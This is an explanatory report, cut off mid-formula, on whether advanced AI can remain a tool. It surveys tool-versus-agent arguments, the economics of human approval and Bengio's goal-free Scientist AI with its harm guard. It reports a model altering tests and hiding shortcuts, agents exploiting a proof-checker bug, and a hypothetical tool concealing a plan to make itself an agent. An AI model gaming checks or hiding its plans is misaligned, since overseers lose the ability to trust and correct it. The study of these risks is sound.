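# Whether advanced AI can be kept a tool, and what that would mean for economies

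## What it means for AI to remain a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, while ordinary software follows steps written by a programmer. For most of its history, AI produced an answer and a person decided what to do with it. Companies now also sell AI that runs code, fills in forms, sends messages and spends money, often without anyone approving each step. Some researchers and campaigners think this change was a mistake, or at least that societies should make it slowly. They want AI to remain a tool that people direct, however powerful it becomes. Whether that is possible, and what it would cost or save an economy, depends a good deal on what counts as a tool.

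### One trip, three systems

Tool AI informs or assists a person who decides and acts. For example, a route planner lists flights and trains from Manchester to Lisbon, with times and prices, and the traveller compares them and buys a ticket on the airline's website. The planner may be better at the job than any human travel agent, but it does not pursue a goal on its own, and it does nothing more once the traveller closes it.

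A travel planner that can also make bookings fills in the passenger's details, holds a seat and shows the total, but it pays only when the traveller presses a button. The software acts in the world, but a person must still approve every step with consequences.

Finally, suppose the traveller types "Lisbon by Tuesday morning, under £400" and puts the phone away. The system chooses and pays for a flight and reserves a hotel. When the airline cancels on Monday night, the system rebooks through Madrid and writes to the hotel about the late arrival. This is an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step.

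*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", the choice of means, which the user grants to the agent. The agent can change its plan as new information comes in and call on other AI systems for help. Because the agent chooses the means, the result can surprise the user. For example, a traveller who never mentioned overnight layovers may get one.

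A travel planner that books a trip once the user approves it is hard to classify as a tool or an agent. Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to judge an AI's suggestions may eventually rubber-stamp them. A traveller who approves bookings without reading them is in practice using an agent. Whether something is a tool therefore depends partly on the software and partly on how the person uses it.

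### Autonomy, reach, capability and generality

Autonomy is how far a system can decide and act without a person's approval, and it comes in degrees. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use five levels, adapted from a 2025 scheme by Feng and colleagues, and name each after the role that remains for the person. Applied to the trip, they look like this:

| The person's role | What the system does |
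|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up trains or fares, one request at a time |
| Collaborator | Drafts an itinerary, which the traveller edits and hands back |
| Consultant | Plans the trip, pausing to ask whether price or speed matters more |
| Approver | Prepares every booking and waits for a yes before paying |
| Observer | Runs the trip while the traveller watches and can step in |

A designer chooses the level, and that choice is separate from how capable the system is. The same large language model (the text-predicting kind of AI behind chatbots) could be used in all five rows. The difference is in the surrounding software, which either shows the proposed booking on a screen or sends it to the airline.

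Safin and Balta add a second scale for what a system can see and affect. They call it agency, but this report calls it "reach" to avoid confusion with "agent". At the lowest level, a system only drafts text from material that someone gives it. Higher up, it can read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, then make changes that are not. Software that alters official records, but only when an official triggers each alteration, has long reach and little autonomy. A program that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page has little reach and a lot of autonomy. The more a system does unsupervised, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so the less reach it should have. An action that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, remains irreversible even if a person approves it.

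Capability is how well a system does a task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems that have one of autonomy, generality or capability but little of the other two. An auction-bidding bot acts by itself but does only one simple task. A small language model will attempt almost any question but doesn't answer very well. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays superbly but does nothing else.

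Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially everything the human mind can do, without help and at or above the level of top experts, a standard that no single human meets. It also mentions a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI by a sum of money, $100 billion.

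### How the idea developed

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. One of his objections was that the institute planned only for an agent that maximises whatever goal its programmers have given it, and not for a tool like Google Maps. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its goal.

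Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after a calculation. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool reports the calculation in a form that a person can use, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. Programmers can replace "execute" with "display" wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought this made deception unlikely, since a route planner gains nothing if the driver takes its route. It may still misinterpret the question and rank a bad route first, but there is no reason to expect it to do so to trick the driver.

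Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an "oracle" as others then discussed it, an agent with its own goals that its makers confine and question. His tool would have no goals of its own and would not seek out data. It would treat its data set, D, as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on gwern.net, traces the phrase "tool mode" to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

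The two-step picture assumes that the steps can be separated, which Karnofsky believed in 2012 of practically all software and, less confidently, of intelligence itself. But developers do not write the calculation inside a modern AI model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers whether they contain anything like a goal. An engineer can still decide whether to connect the model's output to a payment system, but it is much harder to be sure that calculating and pursuing a goal are separate inside the model.

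The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, distinguishes four types of AI. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool, unlike the other three, need not be goal-directed. The system that runs the Lisbon trip is a genie if it stops on arrival, and closer to a sovereign if it manages a firm's travel all year under a standing order to keep costs down. Bostrom saw little difference between genies and sovereigns. He also thought each type could more or less imitate the others, so the categories differ in how people keep control of a system more than in how powerful it can get.

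Grace suggests distinguishing how far a system acts on preferences from how much say people have while it runs. Everyday talk about tools tends to merge the two. In her example, a program reads scientific papers and writes popular books with nobody supervising, yet it does not steer towards any particular outcome. She also doubts that previewing each action helps as much as it seems to. A system has to leave things out of its summary, and if its model of what the person cares about is wrong, it may leave out the detail that matters. For example, a planner that has not been told the traveller uses a wheelchair will not mention that a station has no lift.

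In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than a single machine. These services are a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. Agents are one class of product in his account, but progress does not depend on them. His favourite example is a superb translation system, which might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but whose task is to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler sees no reason why wide knowledge alone should make such a system behave strategically. If he is right, a society could have very general AI without any one system being both general and free to act.

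Interest in keeping AI a tool revived in 2025 because AI companies were turning from assistants to agents. Aguirre reported that March that the companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". That year the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The research organisation RAND also compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them.

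### A danger in the combination

Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He sees the danger in systems that combine high levels of intelligence (what the paragraphs above call capability), generality and autonomy, and does not object to powerful AI in general.

Some check remains on an AI system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. If it lacks autonomy, a person has to act on its answers before they have any effect. If it lacks generality, its scope is predictable. A chess program may find moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. If it lacks high intelligence, people can usually see what it is doing and correct it. A machine with all three could do the full range of people's work without them. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that only humans had all three, and that this combination is what would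 allow machines to replace people wholesale. He worries partly about loss of control, but he argues that mass displacement of workers, concentrated power and conflict between states would remain serious risks even if such systems reliably did as their owners wished.

Keep the Future Human defines Tool AI more broadly than Karnofsky does, including some agents as long as they are narrow and controllable. It sets two conditions for "meaningful human control". People must stay centrally involved and make the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, its developers must offer a guarantee about the limits of what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Current AI is nowhere near meeting the second condition; developers can formally prove such properties only for quite short programs.

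The three-part test is useful, though less precise than it looks. All the properties come in degrees, so regulators need a threshold for "high", which a diagram cannot give them. Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which people combine limited components into something highly general and highly capable while keeping it under strict control. It is not obvious whether such a system stays within the test's safe limits once someone lets it run unattended. Systems that pass the test can also do harm. Keep the Future Human contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger, but even a chainsaw can injure people. Tools within the limits could still help someone run scams or design a chemical weapon, and could put many people out of work.

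### Four ways AI could stay a tool

AI might remain a tool because it proves unable to do more. Until recently, that was the main reason it had. Aguirre wrote that general AI had stayed tool-like partly by design but largely because it was not competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions. Small error rates compound over many steps. If booking a trip takes 20 steps and each succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the whole booking succeeds about 54 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). At 99.5 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that nobody would trust with a credit card into one that many people would. Developers have since made that gain in a good deal of work, so anyone who expects incapacity to keep AI a tool now has to assume a limit above what agents can already do.

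Developers could instead design capable systems without goals, as Karnofsky's tool, many of Drexler's services and Scientist AI are meant to be. But even if one developer does this, another can wrap the tool in software that executes its suggestions.

Laws could restrict AI further. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI and to impose stricter liability on systems that combine his three properties, among other measures. A ban would bind even developers who would rather build agents, provided inspectors can detect violations and enough countries join.

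Progress could also slow through regulation, cost or an agreement among companies. A general slowdown would hold back useful tools along with agents, and it would only postpone the question. Aguirre would accept a postponement. He acknowledges that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

The economic effect of AI remaining a tool depends partly on why it remains one. If AI cannot do more, the economy gives nothing up, because the extra output was never available. If design or law holds it back, some firms could have earned more by using AI as an agent. That lost income is the cost of the restriction, and it gives firms a reason to get around it.

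As of December 2026 agents are in wide use, so preventing autonomy makes sense only for systems that nobody has built yet. Keeping existing systems as tools means limiting or reversing their autonomy. This can be technically simple in a single product. Safin and Balta describe checkpoints, fixed points at which work stops until a person approves. With a checkpoint before payment, an agent that used to arrange a whole trip by itself would plan the trip and ask before paying. Approval takes a person's time, which would be a burden for a firm that has reorganised its work around unattended agents. Models that anyone can download are harder to limit. *Keep the Future Human* notes that users can probably remove whatever safety measures the makers built in, and a government cannot recall the copies.

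### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A conceptual argument like Karnofsky's can reveal a hidden assumption, or show that a conclusion follows if certain things are true of a system. Finding out whether they are true of the systems companies sell requires observation. A mathematical proof is more certain, but it applies only to systems that fit its definitions, and a commercial model may not. Legal history offers cases in which states chose not to use a technology they could have used, and some idea of the conditions under which they did so. It is a weaker guide to software, because people can copy software almost for free.

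Economists use models to work out how growth and wages would change if AI could only assist workers, or if it could also replace them. The results depend on quantities that economists have to estimate from past technologies or assume, such as how easily machines substitute for people. Workplace experiments measure effects directly by comparing workers who are given an AI assistant with others who have none. These experiments usually cover one job for a limited time, with whatever model was current, and cannot show what happens to pay once every firm in the industry has the same assistant. Observational studies of deployed systems and labour markets are much broader, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same year.

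A single security incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, but counting incidents is a poor way to learn how often it does, because companies don't disclose all of them. Scenarios help people check whether a story about the future is consistent, and surveys record what experts expect or what the public wants. If a poll finds that most people want AI to stay a tool, a legislator can learn something about how they might vote, but not whether the engineering will work.

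## Arguments that tools will turn into agents, and the replies

Karnofsky's proposal drew a reply within weeks, and critics have added to it since. Most of them accept that someone could build Tool AI but doubt that it would stay a tool or be as safe as it sounds. Some of their arguments concern firms and engineers, who may have good reasons to turn a tool into an agent. Others concern the software itself, which might drift towards agency whatever its owners intended. We can learn a lot from the success of commercial agents about how firms and engineers behave, but much less about what software would do if people left it as a tool.

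### The cost of waiting for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by a writer who uses the name Gwern, makes an economic argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can go.
2. As AI improves, the slowest step becomes the person who checks its output.
3. In markets and in war, slow competitors lose.
4. So organisations will remove the person, and agents will displace tools.

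The first premise is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern imagines a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Better software could at most double the speed of those decisions.

People can add mistakes as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from about 2007. But chess is a favorable example for this argument because the goal never changes and a lost game does little damage.

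Suppose two firms each use AI to take 200 actions a day, such as issuing refunds and paying suppliers. At the cautious firm, staff spend three minutes approving each action, which takes ten hours a day. The fast firm reviews one action in twenty, which takes half an hour. If staff cost £40 an hour, the fast firm saves £380 a day. Whether it gains overall depends largely on how much damage its unreviewed mistakes cause.

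It also lets through mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. Let *p* be the share of actions the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those mistakes that a reviewer notices, and *C* the cost of a mistake. Approving one action costs £2 in pay and prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *C*. Full approval is the cheaper policy when that product exceeds £2. If reviewers notice half of all mistakes, the thresholds are:

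| Share of actions the AI gets wrong | Full approval pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | £80 |
| 1% | £400 |
| 0.1% | £4,000 |

A firm that issues £30 refunds would soon stop having people approve them, while one that wires large sums might continue. The threshold rises as the AI gets more reliable and as reviewers get bored. If reviewers notice only one mistake in ten, and the AI errs 1 per cent of the time, approval pays only when a mistake costs more than £2,000. So the rubber-stamping that Reed and colleagues warn about weakens the business case for approval as well as its value as a safeguard.

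When disasters are rare, competition can drive out approval even where approval is worth paying for. Suppose that one action in 100,000 goes wrong in a way that costs £1 million, and that a reviewer would catch half of these. Approval then costs £2 per action and prevents an expected loss of £5. But the fast firm takes only about 47,500 unreviewed actions in a year of 250 working days, so it will more likely than not get through its first year without a disaster, having spent £95,000 less on staff than its rival. Competition is especially likely to drive out approval if somebody else would bear the loss.

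In practice, the fast firm would choose its one in twenty deliberately, for example by reviewing the ten largest payments each day. This would keep the savings and remove a good part of the risk. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", but concedes that law or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop their adoption, although the pressure to adopt them would remain.

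### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is more ambitious because it applies even to a buyer who only wants answers. A system learns better when it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which other tools to consult. Those choices are actions, and a system that learns to act well can learn to make them well. Gwern concludes that the best agent will be more intelligent than the best tool.

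The premise about learning is solid. Suppose a program must find the point on a line where the answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are at random points, but only about ten if it can choose each point itself, because each choice can halve the remaining gap. In a larger example, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional strength, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

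Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can decline to act and do whatever a tool would do, so it should perform as well as the tool where acting is useless and better where acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is also about the best possible agent, but firms have to buy agents that training has produced, and those may act when they shouldn't.

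A bigger weakness is how much the word "action" covers. Picking the next photograph to study and wiring money to a supplier are both actions, but wiring money doesn't make the system more intelligent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes the ability to direct one's own work towards a goal from access to an outside environment. A system that has the ability but not the access can split up a question, check partial results, revise its plan and decide when to stop, while the person who asked gets only an answer. Such a system would have very little ability to affect the outside world, yet it would deliver many of the benefits Gwern describes. It would not deliver all of them, because some skills are hard to learn without acting. For instance, a program can't learn to grip things from records of random robot-arm movements, because hardly any of them end in a grip.

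The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a reply to Gwern, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. A model that learns by predicting text can make trillions of small adjustments without waiting for the outcome of an action. Barak put this training at 99.9 per cent of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. He compared the resulting model to a forklift, and said developers add a light adapter to the model to make it a chatbot or a trading agent.

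Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, so the 99.9 per cent figure is probably out of date. The broader point has held up better, since the first popular chatbots could discuss almost anything but did nothing until someone typed. Barak did not claim that tools would earn as much as agents, or that people should approve everything. If agency is only a thin layer, developers can add it with little extra computation.

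### A loop around a planner

According to the wrapper argument, a capable model is easy to turn into an agent. The model can name a sensible next step towards a goal, and ordinary software can carry out the step and report the result back to the model. An agent repeats this loop until it reaches the goal, so anyone with a good planner can make an agent by adding a short program.

Many engineers now define an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", the wording Willison (2025) settled on in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. Here "tools" means things like a search engine or a file editor, which the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. The loop has a stopping condition, and the goal can come from a person or another model.

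*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* describes two early examples, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which had a language model break a goal into subtasks and work through them in a loop. They attracted a lot of attention but got little done. Since then, the models have changed much more than the loop has. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, in January 2025, and the programming agent Codex that May (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). A year later, agents could do far more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

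So the wrapper argument's premises are now true of a wide range of work. Someone can turn a good planner into an agent, but only by writing the loop, and they can put an approval step in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping agency outside the predictor, in surrounding code that people can audit.

That leaves a problem for anyone who would ban agents and encourage tools. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planners that are largely harmless by themselves will speed up the work of whoever later adds goals to them. Improving the permitted tools would therefore make the first illegal agent more capable. The essay tentatively suggests the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planners, so that agents arrive when there is less planning ability for them to use. This makes sense only if people are bound to build agents anyway. The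 essay's evidence for that assumption is mostly a remark that machine-learning researchers love making things, though later events have tended to support the assumption.

### When the best plan is to free the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that a tool might recommend its own promotion:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available.
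2. The best plans use the most effective resources.
3. The AI is itself one of those resources, and an exceptionally effective one.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might have that result as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so obediently, that the tool is in control anyway. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might hide what its plan would do.

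One reader replied that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, and thought that a tool instructed to do a limited job and stop would be relatively safe. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can be one that makes it an agent. He is right, but his argument applies only to a tool that searches almost everything, including changes to itself, whereas a route planner searches only roads.

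Other readers raised a more basic objection, that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. This doesn't seem to follow if the tool recommends the conversion openly. A travel planner might correctly report that the cheapest way to run a firm's travel is to let the planner make the bookings. A human consultant could give the same advice, and the firm could decline it. The objection is much stronger against a tool that conceals its plan, because such a tool chooses its words for their effect on the world. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about question-answering systems. They argue that a system interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text, and that if it aims to minimise future errors, it has an incentive to steer users towards questions with predictable answers.

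Drexler suggests that designers avoid that incentive by having a system score each option by what would happen if the client carried it out, ignoring how the wording of the advice affects the client's choice. Misleading the client then doesn't raise the system's score. Drexler acknowledges that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

Armstrong claimed his result only for a toy set-up and said the real question was how far it generalises. Commercial agents have barely tested his result, because developers turned tools into agents without a tool having to persuade them.

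### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, replied in 2012 that making an AI a tool would not remove most of the danger. Karnofsky had outlined his tool as a short program, and Yudkowsky pointed to four parts that the outline left unexplained: working out what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for a good plan, and explaining that plan. An agent also needs the first three. If the danger lies in getting those three wrong, people building a tool face many of the same problems as people building an agent, and need much the same expertise.

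On a hard problem, no planner can examine every possible plan, so its answer depends on its shortcuts as well as its goal. Explaining the answer can be even harder than finding it. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue's reason for a move was a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

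Programmers could require explanations to leave the user with accurate beliefs, but Yudkowsky thought this could also go wrong. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

That example works only if the program selects reports by their results, so Drexler's way of scoring advice answers it. The difficulty of checking is harder to answer, since a person who can't judge a plan isn't much of a safeguard. But requiring approval still leaves time for a test. Someone who can't verify the protein can send it to a laboratory before anyone takes the drug. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a planning tool might be the best design, but he denied that this was obvious and thought the choice needed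 specialists.

The two also disagreed about ordinary software. Karnofsky believed that nearly all of it worked as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that people mostly notice the programs they interact with, while computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. But these programs act alone only within a tiny range, whereas spreadsheets, search engines and word processors have many uses and never needed autonomy to be worth buying. Past software therefore shows that autonomy is normal in narrow programs and that general tools can sell well without it. It doesn't show what buyers will choose when software is both general and able to act on its own, because until recently they had no such choice.

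### Drive as a product of training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers who reward success in training get whatever behaviour succeeds. On long, difficult tasks, that includes taking initiative, such as finding a way round an obstacle without waiting for help. So training an AI to be more effective tends to make it "more driven", even if its makers wanted a docile tool.

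"Driven" can describe behaviour without implying feelings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines agency as consistently steering towards a target despite obstacles. By that definition, a chess program has agency if it reliably heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not it wants to win.

The supplement's examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by altering the tests. Users reported that it hid such shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some of the other agents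 objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so the agents did not all respond to the pressure for results in the same way.

These cases support the claim that rewarding success can produce persistence nobody requested. But the systems were trying to succeed at a task someone had given them, and the cases do not show goals that outlast the task. They also involve models working as agents, so they provide little evidence about a model that only learns to predict or explain. They give the most reason to doubt that a model trained on long unattended jobs will behave like a simple tool.

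### Bounded services

Drexler accepts that training can be powerful but disputes that it has to produce agents. He argues that AI systems work "in bounded time with bounded resources", and that a system trained under such limits learns to finish within them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents his AI services as linked parts, where one might supply a model of the world, another a plan and a third a decision. Together they can be very competent, although each has only a short-term goal.

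Drexler argues that an all-purpose agent offers no compelling value beyond such a collection. He also sees little competitive reason to hand *strategic* decisions to AI, and thinks people can guide and monitor fast work without approving each step. The managers of the fast firm in the earlier example could set the refund policy and a daily spending limit, then look at a few cases.

This answers Gwern's point about delay well, but it abandons step-by-step approval. A service that issues 190 unreviewed refunds within a budget is still a limited agent. If several services pass work to one another with no person in between, they may also behave like an agent together in ways that none of them does alone. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding this need further study. His case against open-ended agents is therefore stronger than his case for tools that wait for a person's approval.

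### Agents will be built, but tools may survive

As predicted, people built agents in 2025 and 2026, largely for the reasons Gwern gave. Customers wanted things done, and human attention was expensive. Genewein and colleagues think that high capability without agency is possible in theory, but that the pressure to reduce human oversight still pushes developers towards autonomy.

The claim that tools cannot be kept is much stronger. It is true only if agents beat tools in nearly every use, even after firms count the cost of mistakes, and if law and custom are too weak to protect anyone who prefers tools. The approval example gives a reason to doubt the first condition, since an expensive enough mistake reverses the agent's advantage. Accountability gives another. Willison cites a rule from a 1979 IBM training slide that computers must never make management decisions because nobody can hold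 them accountable. Making a model more capable does not make it accountable, and some firms will pay for a person who can take responsibility.

How many AI systems have to remain tools depends on the purpose of keeping them that way. A policy meant to preserve skilled jobs can succeed even if some firms break the rules, but a single violation may defeat a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe that one uncontrolled agent could cause.

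## Designs for capable AI without goals

If training for success produces drive, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a developer who wants a powerful tool could train only for accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design for doing this, called Scientist AI. In June 2026 a larger team led by Bengio proved that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Nobody has yet tested those assumptions on a working Scientist AI.

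### Knowledge without preferences

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The loss of control they fear requires an AI with all three, so removing any one should prevent most cases. They want Scientist AI to have no goals and to act only by reporting probabilities.

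Under one definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates how likely it is that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, although it acquires one if its developers penalize errors on photographs of cats twice as heavily during training. By this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goal. But it can imitate people who have goals, and the further training that makes it a chatbot rewards it for answers that people like.

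The design combines a *world model*, which generates theories about what caused the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions. If three patients in a drug trial have abnormal liver readings, one theory might be that the drug damages the liver, and another that the laboratory used a faulty batch of test kits. The world model gives more weight to theories that are shorter and that predict the data better. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to penalize any theory that encodes a hidden agenda, because the agenda makes the theory longer without making it more accurate.

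Suppose the theory that the drug damages the liver ends up with 30 per cent of the weight, and the theory that the old kits were faulty with 70 per cent. A doctor asks how likely the next patient is to have an abnormal reading with new kits. The chance is 40 per cent if the drug is harmful and 2 per cent if the old kits were faulty. The inference machine averages the two by weight and gives 13.4 per cent (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02). A system that used only the more likely theory would give 2 per cent and miss most of the risk.

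There are far too many theories to average directly, so developers train a neural network to approximate the average, partly using examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to persist.

### Separating facts from claims

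*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 proof, concentrates on the part that answers questions, called the Predictor. Most text records what somebody said, and people lie, boast and make mistakes. So before training, software rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. For example, "Hello!" might become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else counts as a claim and is labelled with its source and date.

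Suppose the drug's manufacturer announces that the drug is safe. The training data record only that the manufacturer said so. The Predictor has to treat "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation of the announcement and estimate its probability. If the manufacturer would make this announcement about 95 per cent of safe drugs and 80 per cent of harmful ones, the announcement lowers the probability that the drug is harmful only from 30 per cent to about 27 per cent.

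Training pushes the Predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining starting assumptions with the evidence. The training objective measures error and reaches zero only when the Predictor gives exactly those probabilities. Bengio's team calls such answers honest because they depend on the evidence and not on their possible effects, though they can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

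The team specifies what the labelling software must do but does not provide the software. It is also uncertain whether "the drug is safe" would keep its intended meaning inside the Predictor in fields where nearly all the evidence consists of people's statements. The team expects it would, because a single fact can explain many people's statements at once, but leaves the question to experiments.

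### Training that ignores consequences

Under "consequence-invariant" training, developers must not reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning towards real-world results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate one, because a version could become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor is still allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can use what happened after a release as data for a later training run.

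The formal definition is met if swapping equally likely futures would not change how training treats a Predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts. A Predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio's team acknowledges that the symmetry therefore protects against only some hidden targets.

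Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If a trusted system gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of collapse, depositors may stay calm, while a forecast of 90 per cent may start a run. Either forecast could be accurate once it is public, and a system that picks between them is influencing the world. Scientist AI leaves the choice to the *scaffold*, the code around the Predictor, which must follow written rules that people can audit. This moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the scaffold, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, and someone still has to write the rule for choosing between them.

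### A guard with a harm threshold

The scaffold can also use the Predictor as a guard. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to interrupt an essential service, and the scaffold compares the estimate with a limit.

In the 2026 proof, the guard obtains two probabilities of harm, one assuming that the answer or action goes ahead and one assuming that it does not. It then compares their log-odds. For a probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The guard blocks anything that raises the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. If α is 0.5, the odds can rise by a factor of about 1.65 before the guard steps in. Suppose the harm is an outage in a hospital's records system:

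| Proposed action | Risk if blocked | Risk if allowed | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fix | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Allowed |
| Larger update | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Blocked |
| Emergency patch during an attack | 20% | 25% | 0.29 | Allowed |

This threshold limits relative risk, so the guard blocks an update that raises the probability of a rare harm by a tenth of a percentage point but allows a patch that raises the probability of a common one by five points. It also treats doing nothing as the cautious choice, which may be wrong if a hospital has a security flaw to fix. Bengio's team leaves such cases for separate analysis.

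Small risks can also accumulate. If the hospital installs ten minor fixes and each multiplies the odds of an outage by 1.5, the guard allows all ten, yet the risk rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. The proof therefore uses a separate limit for the total, and has to assume that a guard with ideal probabilities would stay within it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Real training stops short of the ideal probabilities, and some imperfect Predictors would be dangerous. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guard would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than the total limit, compared with never releasing an answer. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

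probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

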